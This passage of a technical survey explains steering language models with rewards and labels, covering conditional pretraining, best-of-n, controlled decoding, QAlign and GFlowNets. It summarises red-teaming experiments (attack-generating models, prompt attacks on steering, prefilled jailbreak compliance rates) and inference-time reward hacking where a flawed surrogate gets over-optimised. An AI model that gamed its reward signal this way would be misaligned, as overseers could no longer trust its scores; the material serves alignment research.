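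The subtracted term can also represent text to avoid. For example, a developer could subtract the model's predictions under the label "bad". *UniDetox* (2025) describes a related method called DExperts, which subtracts the predictions of a second model trained on toxic text.

### Good and bad labels in pretraining

The founding experiment on language models is by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and gave every segment of text (a sentence, or a line of code) a reward $R$. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

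- Conditional training puts a "good" token before each segment whose reward reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before every other segment. To use the model, a developer starts the text with "good".
- Filtering drops documents with a low average reward and repeats the rest, so that the total number of training tokens stays the same.
- Unlikelihood training imitates good segments as usual, but lowers the probability of each token in bad segments by maximising $\log(1 - \pi)$.
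- Reward-weighted regression imitates every segment with a weight of $e^{R/\beta}$.
- Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts from $R$ a learned estimate of the reward expected at that point.

The experiment had three tasks. In the toxicity task, a classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was offensive. In the privacy task, a detector counted items of personal information, such as names and email addresses. The last task was to write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide, which an automatic style checker enforces.

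Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the classifier's toxicity estimates. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of 92%. Conditional training also scored best on personal information, while filtering scored best on code style. The two regression methods helped only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little on the other tasks.

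The same scorers labelled the training data and scored the results, so part of the measured improvement could come from toxic text that the toxicity classifier misses. This matters less for code style, where passing the checker is nearly the same as meeting the goal.

Conditional training did little harm to models' abilities on text. The models predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately than ordinarily pretrained models, and nearly matched them after fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks. But conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining on programming problems. Filtering was the only alternative that closed the gap, which it did when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied.

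**Red-teaming.** Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it built on the prompts that had worked best so far. After the last round, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training resisted the toxicity attacks even better but was the weakest method on personal information. Every model's output kept getting worse each round without levelling off, so more rounds would presumably have done more damage.

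They also tested using feedback only at fine-tuning, by taking models partway through ordinary pretraining and switching to conditional training for the remaining tokens. The personal-information score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels for only the last half of the tokens, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

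These results support using feedback from the start, but they don't show that early labels matter more than late ones, because the models with labels throughout also saw two to ten times as much labelled text. The results also don't include a comparison with RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues couldn't get competitive results from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Adding labels during fine-tuning

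Labelling can work during fine-tuning alone. Hu and colleagues, whose filtering experiment had mixed results, also tried a method called conditional alignment. They wrote each answer's surrogate reward into the prompt as a number and trained the model to predict the answer from the request and the number. When generating answers, they requested a reward of 5, although most training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

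GPT-4 gave conditional alignment an average score of 7.06, level with RLHF and a full point above filtering. Reward-weighted regression came last at 5.62, below even ordinary supervised fine-tuning, possibly because its weights differed too little between good and bad answers. Hu and colleagues used $\beta = 5$, so an answer with a reward of 2.5 counted only 2.7 times as much as one with −2.5, and training still gave substantial weight to answers that people had rejected. Human graders also rated conditional alignment level with RLHF, but they judged helpfulness, clarity and tone, not whether the answers were true.

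A score leaves out most of what a reviewer would say about an answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback as the label instead. It trains a model, called a feedback-conditional policy, to predict an answer from the problem and a comment on that answer, such as "correct but verbose". When using the trained model, a developer supplies the comment that a good answer would deserve.

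If $c$ is the comment, the ideal result is $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of answers $x$ that would receive it. As with a score, this is also the optimum of the RLHF objective, here with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log p(c \mid x)$. RLHF would need the exact probability that a reviewer will write a particular comment, which nobody can calculate, whereas training on pairs of comments and answers needs only samples. This training also minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF, so it most heavily penalises giving too little probability to answers that would receive the comment.

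To test this, Luo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems, kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and used GPT-5-nano to write the comments. Offline training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on only the correct answers raised it to 30.4%.

In a further stage, the model wrote new answers conditioned on positive comments, received new feedback on them, and trained on the results. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% for GRPO, which used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. This result is not evidence about offline training, because GPT-5-nano stood in for human reviewers and supplied new judgements throughout. When the requested comments praised conciseness, answers in this stage kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so comments about length had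 to be removed.

### Larger models and more detailed labels

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. It labelled only the passages that a classifier judged unsafe, by scattering a special warning tag through them. During generation, the decoding algorithm keeps several possible continuations at each step, checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

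Maini and colleagues' main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. After safety fine-tuning, the rate was close to zero for every model. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, and the rate rose to 38.8% for a model with standard pretraining, but only to about 8% for the model with their full method.

The tag accounts for only part of this difference. Rewriting unsafe text to explain its dangers, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, had already reduced the rate to 20.0%. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with the tag in pretraining, but here too, labelling earlier meant labelling much more text.

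In *Steerable by Design* (November 2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues replaced "good" and "bad" with 844 labels for features of the text. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, the model received a list of some features that were present and some that were absent.

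The labels enter through a separate channel that the text can't change. An ordinary model has to infer what kind of document it is writing from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can push it into writing like Reddit. A model given labels has less to infer. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts them itself for the next stretch of text, and a user steers it by shifting those predictions.

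Castillo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could cancel the steering by adding text to the prompt. A language model wrote and revised the attacks to remove the chosen concept from the replies while keeping them fluent. Steering through the labels kept 92% of its original strength, compared with 26% for a similar-sized Qwen model with ordinary instructions in its prompt. The fairest comparison is with an older model that they fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt. This model steered more strongly than the labels before the attack, and kept 85% of its strength under attack. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model lost 21 of 47 concepts, while the labelled model lost 2 of 37.

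The protection covers only the text. Attacks that wrote directly into the model's internal activity weakened the labels about as much as other steering methods. The tests measured control over chosen concepts, and none of the 844 labels indicates whether a text is good.

The labelled model scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the older model. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating their data, which the model saw nearly ten times. Labelling took 5–10% of their computing budget, but they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had expected labelling to take little compute, and with a small classifier it probably still does.

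Labels chosen before pretraining are also hard to change without retraining the model. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead leaves the model's parameters fixed and learns fewer than ten artificial tokens for each safety category. Developers can then add or remove these tokens.

### Labelling bad examples or filtering them out

Several of these experiments directly compare filtering, which removes bad examples, with labelling, which keeps them and marks them as bad. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the decision transformer results use the best filtering cut-off that Chen and colleagues tried.

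| Experiment | Filtering | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, simulated robots | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, Breakout | 108.2 | 267.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, Pong | 72.7 | 106.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 score | 6.05 | 7.06 |
| Luo and colleagues, mathematics, offline | 30.4 | 28.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, general reasoning, offline | 44.6 | 43.5 |

Labelling helped most when data were scarce. The robot datasets were large, and filtering them to imitate only the best tenth worked as well as labelling everything. The Atari experiments used only 1% of the available recordings, and on Breakout and Pong, filtering did worse than imitating all the data without labels, so the discarded games must have contained useful information. Luo and colleagues' filter had an advantage because it used information about which answers were correct, while the model trained on labelled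 data had to learn from brief comments.

A model can learn a great deal from bad text. An insulting post may still contain correct grammar and facts, and a program with poor style may still work. Filtering out bad text discards this useful content too, which probably explains why filtering reduced capabilities the most in two of Korbak and colleagues' three tasks.

A model also needs to handle bad text that other people write. When Maini and colleagues pretrained on only the safest text, the attack success rate rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe material it has never seen. Labelling individual sentences may help, because documents often contain a good sentence after a bad one, which shows the model how acceptable text can follow unacceptable text. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole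 documents.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar effect without labels. Adding 10% toxic text to the pretraining data raised a toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5. But when the researchers also steered the model's internal activity away from toxicity, the score fell to 16.3, lower than with any other method they compared. They argue that training on toxic text gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to steer away from.

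A drawback of this training is that the model also learns to produce bad text on request. Luo and colleagues' model solved 68.5% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark when given a fully positive comment, but only 17.1% when given a fully negative one. Before training, it had solved 63.8%. When Hu and colleagues requested a reward of −5 for a question about time management, their model replied with an instruction to write code for differential equations.

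A company that runs the model on its own servers can stop users from entering the "bad" label, but anyone who has the model's parameters can enter it. This does little harm if the label produces wrong answers about time management, but a model that has learned to write working malware under the label still has that ability. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cautions that its methods probably need additions for subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Filtering has an advantage over labelling for such knowledge, because the model never learns it from the data.

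## Steering an unchanged model with a surrogate reward

Training on labels changes the language model's parameters. A forward method can instead keep them fixed and use the surrogate reward during or just after generation. The usual target is the tilted distribution, proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $p(x)$ is the language model's probability of $x$ and $r(x)$ is the surrogate reward.

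The main difficulty is that the reward model scores whole answers, but the language model generates them one token at a time. The reward for an answer that begins "The best treatment is" depends on words the language model hasn't generated yet.

### The exact rule for the next token

Let $h$ be the text so far, and let $p(h)$ be the probability that the reference model's answer begins with $h$. Define

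$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\left[ e^{r(x)/\beta} \right],$$

which averages the exponentiated reward over all the ways the reference model might complete the text. Adding up the tilted probabilities of every answer that begins with $h$ gives $p(h)V(h)/Z$. For answers that begin with $h$ followed by the token $w$, the total is $p(hw)V(hw)/Z$. Dividing the second total by the first gives the tilted distribution's probability for the next token:

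$$\pi_\beta(w \mid h) = p(w \mid h)\,\frac{V(hw)}{V(h)}.$$

So the exact rule multiplies each token's usual probability by the expected exponentiated reward of the completions that would follow it, then rescales.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how many sampling attempts this can save. Suppose that tilting doubles the probability of each token in a 20-token answer. The whole answer is then $2^{20}$ times as likely, so a procedure that samples complete answers and rejects most of them may need about a million attempts. With exact values of $V$, sampling token by token needs about two attempts per token, or about 40 in all.

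$V(h)$ can rarely be computed exactly, because it averages over a huge number of completions. It can be estimated from a sample, but when $\beta$ is small the average can depend almost entirely on rare completions. In the example with five kinds of answer, E supplies 85% of the average at $\beta = 0.5$, but 99% of the time a sample of 100 completions would include no E answers.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled completions sparingly. The method generates many partial answers in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops others. When a copy has a low reward, the method rewrites its last part, then decides whether to keep the change by sampling a few continuations of both versions to estimate their values. Without further training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 87.8% on a programming benchmark and 78.4% on Math500, ahead of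 GRPO on both.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids partial answers because it only chooses among $n$ complete ones. A computer can generate them in parallel, but this takes $n$ times as much compute as generating one answer, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns $x$ with probability

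$$F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n.$$

For a top-scoring answer with reference probability $p$, this is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The same formula works for the five kinds of answer if we treat each kind as a single answer:

| $n$ | Probability of E | Average surrogate reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.38 | 3.62 |
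| 10,000 | 63% | 6.53 | 1.47 |

The true reward peaks at about 3.90 near $n = 200$, a point that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the general pattern as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Drawing more samples keeps helping if correct answers dominate the extreme top of the reward range, but eventually does harm if incorrect answers dominate it, as E does here, even when correct answers are far more common overall.

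Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the $n$ samples, so it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. A quantiliser that keeps the top $1/n$ has the same limit and needs $n$ samples on average. With $n = 50$, both produce an E about 0.5% of the time. The average true reward is lower for best-of-50 (3.62) than for the quantiliser (3.98) because 36% of the best-of-50 batches contain nothing better than a C.

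Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 8.2 at $n = 10{,}000$.

Best-of-n resembles tilting with a temperature that falls as $n$ grows. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approximate the matching temperature $\beta$ as about $0.42\sigma$ for $n = 100$ and $0.27\sigma$ for $n = 10{,}000$. The match isn't guaranteed in general. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution comes closer to tilting when rewards are uniformly distributed.

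### Controlled decoding

A developer can also train a small model to judge partial answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a prefix scorer to predict the average reward the reference model would get if it continued from the text so far.

They train the scorer in two ways. The first, taken from an earlier method called FUDGE, samples many answers from the reference model and trains the scorer to predict each answer's final reward from every partial version of it. The second can use a fixed dataset of scored answers. It trains the scorer to give a finished answer a score equal to its reward, and a partial answer a score equal to the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

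The software can then use the scorer at every token, multiplying the token's usual probability by $e^{\lambda \hat V(hw)}$, where $\hat V$ is the predicted average reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Alternatively, it can sample $K$ short continuations, or blocks, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat from there. This method still generates $K$ tokens for every token it keeps, but the user can start reading after the first block.

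In an experiment that rewarded long answers, Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Length is an easy test because the surrogate reward is itself the goal. On helpfulness and harmlessness, block selection helped substantially but fell short of best-of-n, and the token-by-token version gave little improvement. The scorer agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it.

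Controlled decoding doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, even with a perfect scorer, because the scorer predicts the average of $r$, whereas the exact rule uses the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show the difference with a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. The right branch earns 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.05. If the reference model is equally likely to take either branch and $\beta = 0.1$, controlled decoding goes right 38% of the time. The exact rule goes right 99.8% of the time, because later choices can also be steered towards the reward of 1.

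Their own method, Q♯, learns the whole distribution of final rewards from each partial answer, which is enough to calculate $V$ for any $\beta$. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 69.1% correctly on its own, 77.8% with controlled decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. The KL divergence was 6.39 for controlled decoding and 2.65 for Q♯. Q♯ collects rewards for new answers during training, and these rewards came from checking the solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how well Q♯ would work with a faulty surrogate. The exact rule could do worse than controlled decoding in that case, because if the reward of 1 on the right branch were a mistake, the exact rule would favour that branch and controlled decoding would mostly avoid it.

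Small errors in the scorer can also build up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, a, b and c, where all texts without a c are equally good. Suppose the scorer is right except that it overrates a partial text by 10% whenever the last token is an a. At each step the software then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 tokens it writes about 524 a's instead of 500, an error of one and a half standard deviations. Their remedy lets the software randomly add or erase tokens, with probabilities that depend on the scorer and the language model. In the long run this random walk produces finished answers in exactly the right proportions, even if the scores of partial answers are somewhat wrong.

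### Rewriting an answer many times

The erasing procedure is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith introduced in April 2025, uses a simpler chain that needs no scorer for partial answers. It starts with one complete answer from the reference model and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer $x$.
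2. Keep the text before that position and let the language model write a new ending, which gives a new answer $x'$.
3. Accept $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{ 1,\ e^{(r(x') - r(x))/\beta}\, \frac{|x|}{|x'|} \right\},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in tokens. Otherwise keep $x$.

The language model's probabilities cancel out of this formula, because the target favours answers that are likely under the model, and the model already proposes those answers more often. The method therefore works even with a commercial model that returns only text, provided that it can continue a partial answer. The ratio of lengths corrects for each position being less likely to be chosen in a longer answer.

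If the chain runs for long enough, its answers follow the tilted distribution. With $\beta = 1$ and answers of equal length, the chain accepts a change from D to C 37% of the time, from D to E always, and from E back to D only 1.8% of the time. In the long run, 3.1% of its answers are E. Extra computation brings the share of E closer to 3.1% without raising that limit, whereas it moves best-of-n towards returning only E. A bad choice of $\beta$ is still dangerous, since the long-run share of E is 85% at $\beta = 0.5$. Faria and Smith set $\beta$ so that the chain accepts about half of the new answers, which keeps it moving but is not directly related to how reliable the reward model is.

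To get a single reply from these samples, QAlign takes the most common final answer or, for open-ended tasks, the sample that overlaps most in wording with the others. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common answer from ordinary samples and ignores rewards. Each method generated 1,024 answers to each question, using a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The last row uses a DPO-trained version of that model.

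| Method | Math500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO with majority voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Best-of-n did much worse than a method that ignored the reward model, while QAlign got useful information from the same reward model. QAlign's advantage over DPO is less clear, because the DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks and QAlign's higher average comes from TruthfulQA and Math500. QAlign also has to repeat its search for every question, and the steps of a chain must run one after another, whereas DPO only has to train the model once.

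### Following the reward's gradient

Best-of-n and QAlign can only choose among answers that the language model proposes, so both may take a long time to find a good answer if good answers are very rare. Gradient methods instead use the surrogate to suggest changes. An early example, Plug and Play Language Models (2019), used the gradient of a classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations before each token, without changing the language model's parameters.

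An optimiser can't change a token by a small step. But if the reward model represents each token as a one-hot vector, the gradient with respect to that vector estimates how the reward would change under every possible substitution. One backward pass computes all of these estimates. They are rough, and acting on them everywhere can ruin the text.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, therefore intervene only where the language model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. At each such point they insert the token the gradient favours most, and the language model continues until its next uncertain point. They try a few versions of each stretch of text and keep the one with the highest reward. In one test, the inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

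Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was tested on harmful requests where the attacker had already written the start of a compliant reply. The model complied with 54.0% on its own, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with gradient guidance. Removing the gradient from the procedure raised compliance to 38.0%, from 26.0% in the matching run, so the gradient accounts for much of the reduction. With guidance, the model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, which was more than with best-of-64 (0.4%) but less than on its own. On a smaller model, guidance reduced compliance with attacks only slightly more than the best alternative did.

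The extra time depends on the length of the answers. For 100 short chat replies, gradient guidance took 252 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. For 100 harder reasoning questions, gradient guidance took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293.

Earlier gradient methods often add random noise to sample approximately from a distribution that favours high rewards. Lin and Zhang found that random choices made the text unstable, so they always take the top token, and their output follows no stated distribution. They report that their method's accuracy kept rising with more computation, while best-of-n's peaked and fell. But they tried at most 8 versions of each stretch of text, and the surrogate reward stayed well below the levels that best-of-n reached. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would withstand equally strong optimisation.

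### Training a sampler once

All four procedures repeat their search for every new answer. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, moves that work into training, where it learns to generate each output with probability proportional to a chosen positive function. To steer a language model, that function can be $p(x)R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is positive and rises with the surrogate reward. *Proof Flow* (2024) describes this as replacing computation at the time of use with computation during training, so that the same training is used for every later answer. The original language model, which provides $p(x)$, stays unchanged, and a second model, often a copy of it, is trained as the sampler $q(x)$.

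For text written from left to right, one common training loss is the average of

$$\left( \log Z + \log q(x) - \log p(x) - \log R(x) \right)^2,$$

where training also learns the number $Z$. If the loss is zero for every output, then $q(x) = p(x)R(x)/Z$, as intended. With $R(x) = e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the target is the tilted distribution again, and the loss is the one from Direct Reward Optimisation divided by $\beta^2$, with the baseline $V(x)$ for each prompt equal to $\beta \log Z$. Unlike Direct Reward Optimisation, a GFlowNet usually writes new answers during training, and the surrogate scores them.

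*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses a language model as the sampler and gives it the prompt as input, so that it can handle prompts it has not seen. Later work applied the approach to larger reasoning models. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate network that earlier versions used to learn $Z$. Its 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, within 25 points of OpenAI's o3-mini. Because tests can check a program, this result is better evidence that the training works at scale than of how it copes with a faulty surrogate.

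Sampling in proportion to reward keeps a variety of answers, which helps when the surrogate is slightly inaccurate. Suppose ten answers are equally likely under the reference model and have surrogate rewards between 4.9 and 5.1, but the top one has a flaw that the surrogate reward doesn't reflect. A maximiser returns the flawed answer every time, while a sampler with $R(x) = r(x)$ returns it about 10% of the time. Variety is especially useful in protein design, where a laboratory can test a batch of candidates, because near-copies may fail together but a varied batch probably contains some that work. *Flow of Spans* (2026) lists biological sequence design among the uses of GFlowNets for this reason.

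Protection against large mistakes, however, depends on how steeply $R$ rises. In the five-answer example, sampling in proportion to $p(x)r(x)$ produces an E just 0.04% of the time, but raises the average true reward only from 1.92 to 2.21. An exponential $R$ gives the tilted distribution, which produces E far more often.

### A replaceable reward

A GFlowNet must be retrained whenever the reward changes, but the other forward methods can switch rewards from one answer to the next. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made answers longer. They corrected this by subtracting a length score during generation, which required no retraining but reduced helpfulness and harmlessness to some extent. They also used a prefix scorer with two larger language models that it had not been trained with, and it still performed about as well as best-of-n. A developer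 who discovers that the reward model overrates E could likewise replace the reward model, without the relabelling and retraining that score labels would require.

The drawback is that the surrogate has to score new outputs, and the procedure selects the ones it scores highest. A developer who labels 1,000 existing answers has a 10% chance of including an E, and takes that risk only once. Best-of-100 draws 100 new answers for every request, so E could appear each time. E is selected for only 1% of requests, but over 100 requests there is a 63% chance that at least one user receives it.

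## Aiming above the best scores in the data, and checking the result

Whichever method they use, developers can extrapolate by requesting a score higher than any in the dataset. If the best answer in the data scored 6 and a developer requests a 9, Bayes' rule gives no result, but the generator still produces an answer, which depends on how the network happens to generalise from lower scores. Forward methods also extrapolate whenever their search reaches outputs with a higher surrogate reward than anything in the data.

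A higher score can require quite different things of the model, as three invented examples show:

- **Recombining features.** An explanation starts with 2 points, gains 3 for being correct and gains 3 for being clear. The dataset contains explanations that are correct but muddled and others that are clear but wrong, all scoring 5. One that was both correct and clear would score 8, and the model has seen examples of each quality.
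- **Continuing a trend.** Summaries of 400, 300 and 200 words scored 4, 5 and 6. A request for a 7 should therefore produce about 100 words, which may well be a better summary. But by the same trend, an empty page would score 8.
- **Supplying something new.** The dataset contains only failed proofs of a theorem, scored from 0 to 4 for partial progress, and a complete proof would score 10. The scored examples contain no information about the missing step. A pretrained model may know the step from a textbook, but then the scores did not teach it.

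The developer supplies only a target score, which doesn't show whether the model has to recombine features from the data or extend a trend beyond it. Image generators readily draw an astronaut on horseback, which suggests that recombination can work well. Extending a trend is riskier because the trend may stop just beyond the data.

### When conditioning on results works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied models like the decision transformer, which choose each action given a requested return. With unlimited data, such a model takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

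$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $g$ is the requested return and $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the recordings take that action. This is Bayes' rule again, with actions in place of outputs.

They prove that the model's average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. From every starting point, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recordings earn the requested return. An action has an unusual result with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that each reward is subtracted from the requested return as it arrives, as in the decision transformer.

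If nothing is random and the recordings include the best achievable return, requesting that return recovers the best possible behaviour. A little randomness weakens the guarantee considerably. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and five steps, the bound allows a shortfall of 3 when the highest possible return is 5. The theorem gives no guarantee for extrapolation, because $\alpha$ is zero if no recording earned the requested return.

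One of their examples can be adapted to a chatbot. The chatbot can give a careful answer, which always scores 0.9, or a guess, which scores 1 if it is right (10% of the time) and 0 if it is wrong. The data contain equal numbers of each. Every answer that scored 1 was a lucky guess, so a model asked for a score of 1 always guesses, and its average score is 0.1.

Requesting 0.9 would solve this problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad strategy succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The only possible requests are for success or failure. Each strategy produces half of the successes, so a model asked for success uses each strategy half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, although always using the good strategy would succeed in 90%.

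Averaging several ratings of each answer would not help with the guesses, because a right guess is still right when somebody else rates it.

**Rare successes.** Conditioning can also fail when each action always has the same result. Suppose the first choice leads to one of two paths, each with at most $H$ steps. The better path gives a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded behaviour continues along it with a probability of only 0.1 at each step. The worse path gives 0.5 per step, and the probability of continuing is 0.5. Reaching a total reward of 5 takes five steps on the better path and ten on the worse one. Since $0.5^{10}$ is about 98 times $0.1^5$, nearly all recordings with a total of 5 follow the worse path, and a model conditioned on a total of 5 follows it too. Only a total above $H/2$ identifies the better path, and the probability of such a total is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one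 in ten billion when $H = 20$.

Dynamic programming, the standard alternative, avoids this problem by estimating the value of each step and combining the estimates. It needs examples of the individual steps but not of a complete success. Controlled decoding can train its prefix scorer in the same way.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that these models can't, in general, combine parts of different recordings, even with unlimited data. In their example, some recordings start at one point and always make a bad final choice, while others start elsewhere and always make a good one. The best route begins like the first group and ends like the second, but no recording follows it, so no label leads the model to it. The models fail because each label describes a whole recording. Similarly, an answer with a brilliant first half and a poor second half gets one middling score, which doesn't show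 which half was good.

In one experiment, an object moved around a plane with a goal at the centre. The reward was 1 at the goal, -1 in a ring around it, and 0 everywhere else. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so few, if any, had a positive total reward, or return. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as the best dynamic programming method.

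Dynamic programming also did better on most of the standard benchmark datasets tested. The decision transformer did better on one with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect. With 5,000 expert recordings of the same task, dynamic programming matched it. Conditioning therefore seems best suited to small datasets of fairly good behaviour, where it doesn't have to improve on the data by much.

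### Guarantees for diffusion models

Diffusion models have guarantees that show how the error grows with the requested score. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, start with a small scored dataset and a much larger unscored one. They fit a surrogate to the scored examples, use it to label the others, and train a diffusion model to generate an example given its label. If $a$ is the requested reward and $f(x)$ the true reward, then

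$$a - \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \le E_{\text{surrogate}} + E_{\text{inside}} + E_{\text{outside}}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the surrogate. Of the other two, one comes from the diffusion model's errors among valid designs and the other from the invalid designs it produces. For the proof, Yuan and colleagues assume that valid designs lie in a flat $d$-dimensional region of a larger space and that the reward is linear within that region.

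In a special case, $E_{\text{inside}}$ grows in proportion to $a$ while $a$ is below $d$, and in proportion to $a^2$ above it. Halving $E_{\text{inside}}$ takes 64 times as many unscored examples. The change at $d$ doesn't mark a safe target, because rewards in this model have a standard deviation of at most 1. With $d = 16$, the faster growth therefore begins at least 16 standard deviations above the average, far beyond anything a dataset would contain. The formula also leaves out constant factors.

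In a simulation with $d = 16$, the average true reward at first rose almost in line with the requested reward, then fell as the requested reward increased further. The designs had moved out of the valid region, and their distribution away from the training data.

Yuan and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, towards a reward that happened to favour colourful natural scenes. Higher targets made the images more vivid and raised the surrogate reward. But they also widened the gap between surrogate and true reward, and the images eventually deteriorated. This experiment tested a forward method, since it used the surrogate's gradient.

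For an inverse method, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) proves a guarantee that doesn't require estimating the reward function, but the error still depends on how far the requested distribution is from the data.

### Scores too rare to learn

If a generator had learned the distribution of outputs and scores perfectly, asking it for a one-in-a-trillion score would be as effective as searching through about a trillion samples. The practical objection is that the generator can't learn what such outputs look like, because a dataset of a million samples has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing even one.

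The model could have a very low training loss and still be wrong about every output that scores above the best in the data, because the loss is an average and these outputs hardly affect it. If the model's loss on each of them were 1,000 higher than it should be, the average over all outputs would rise by only a billionth.

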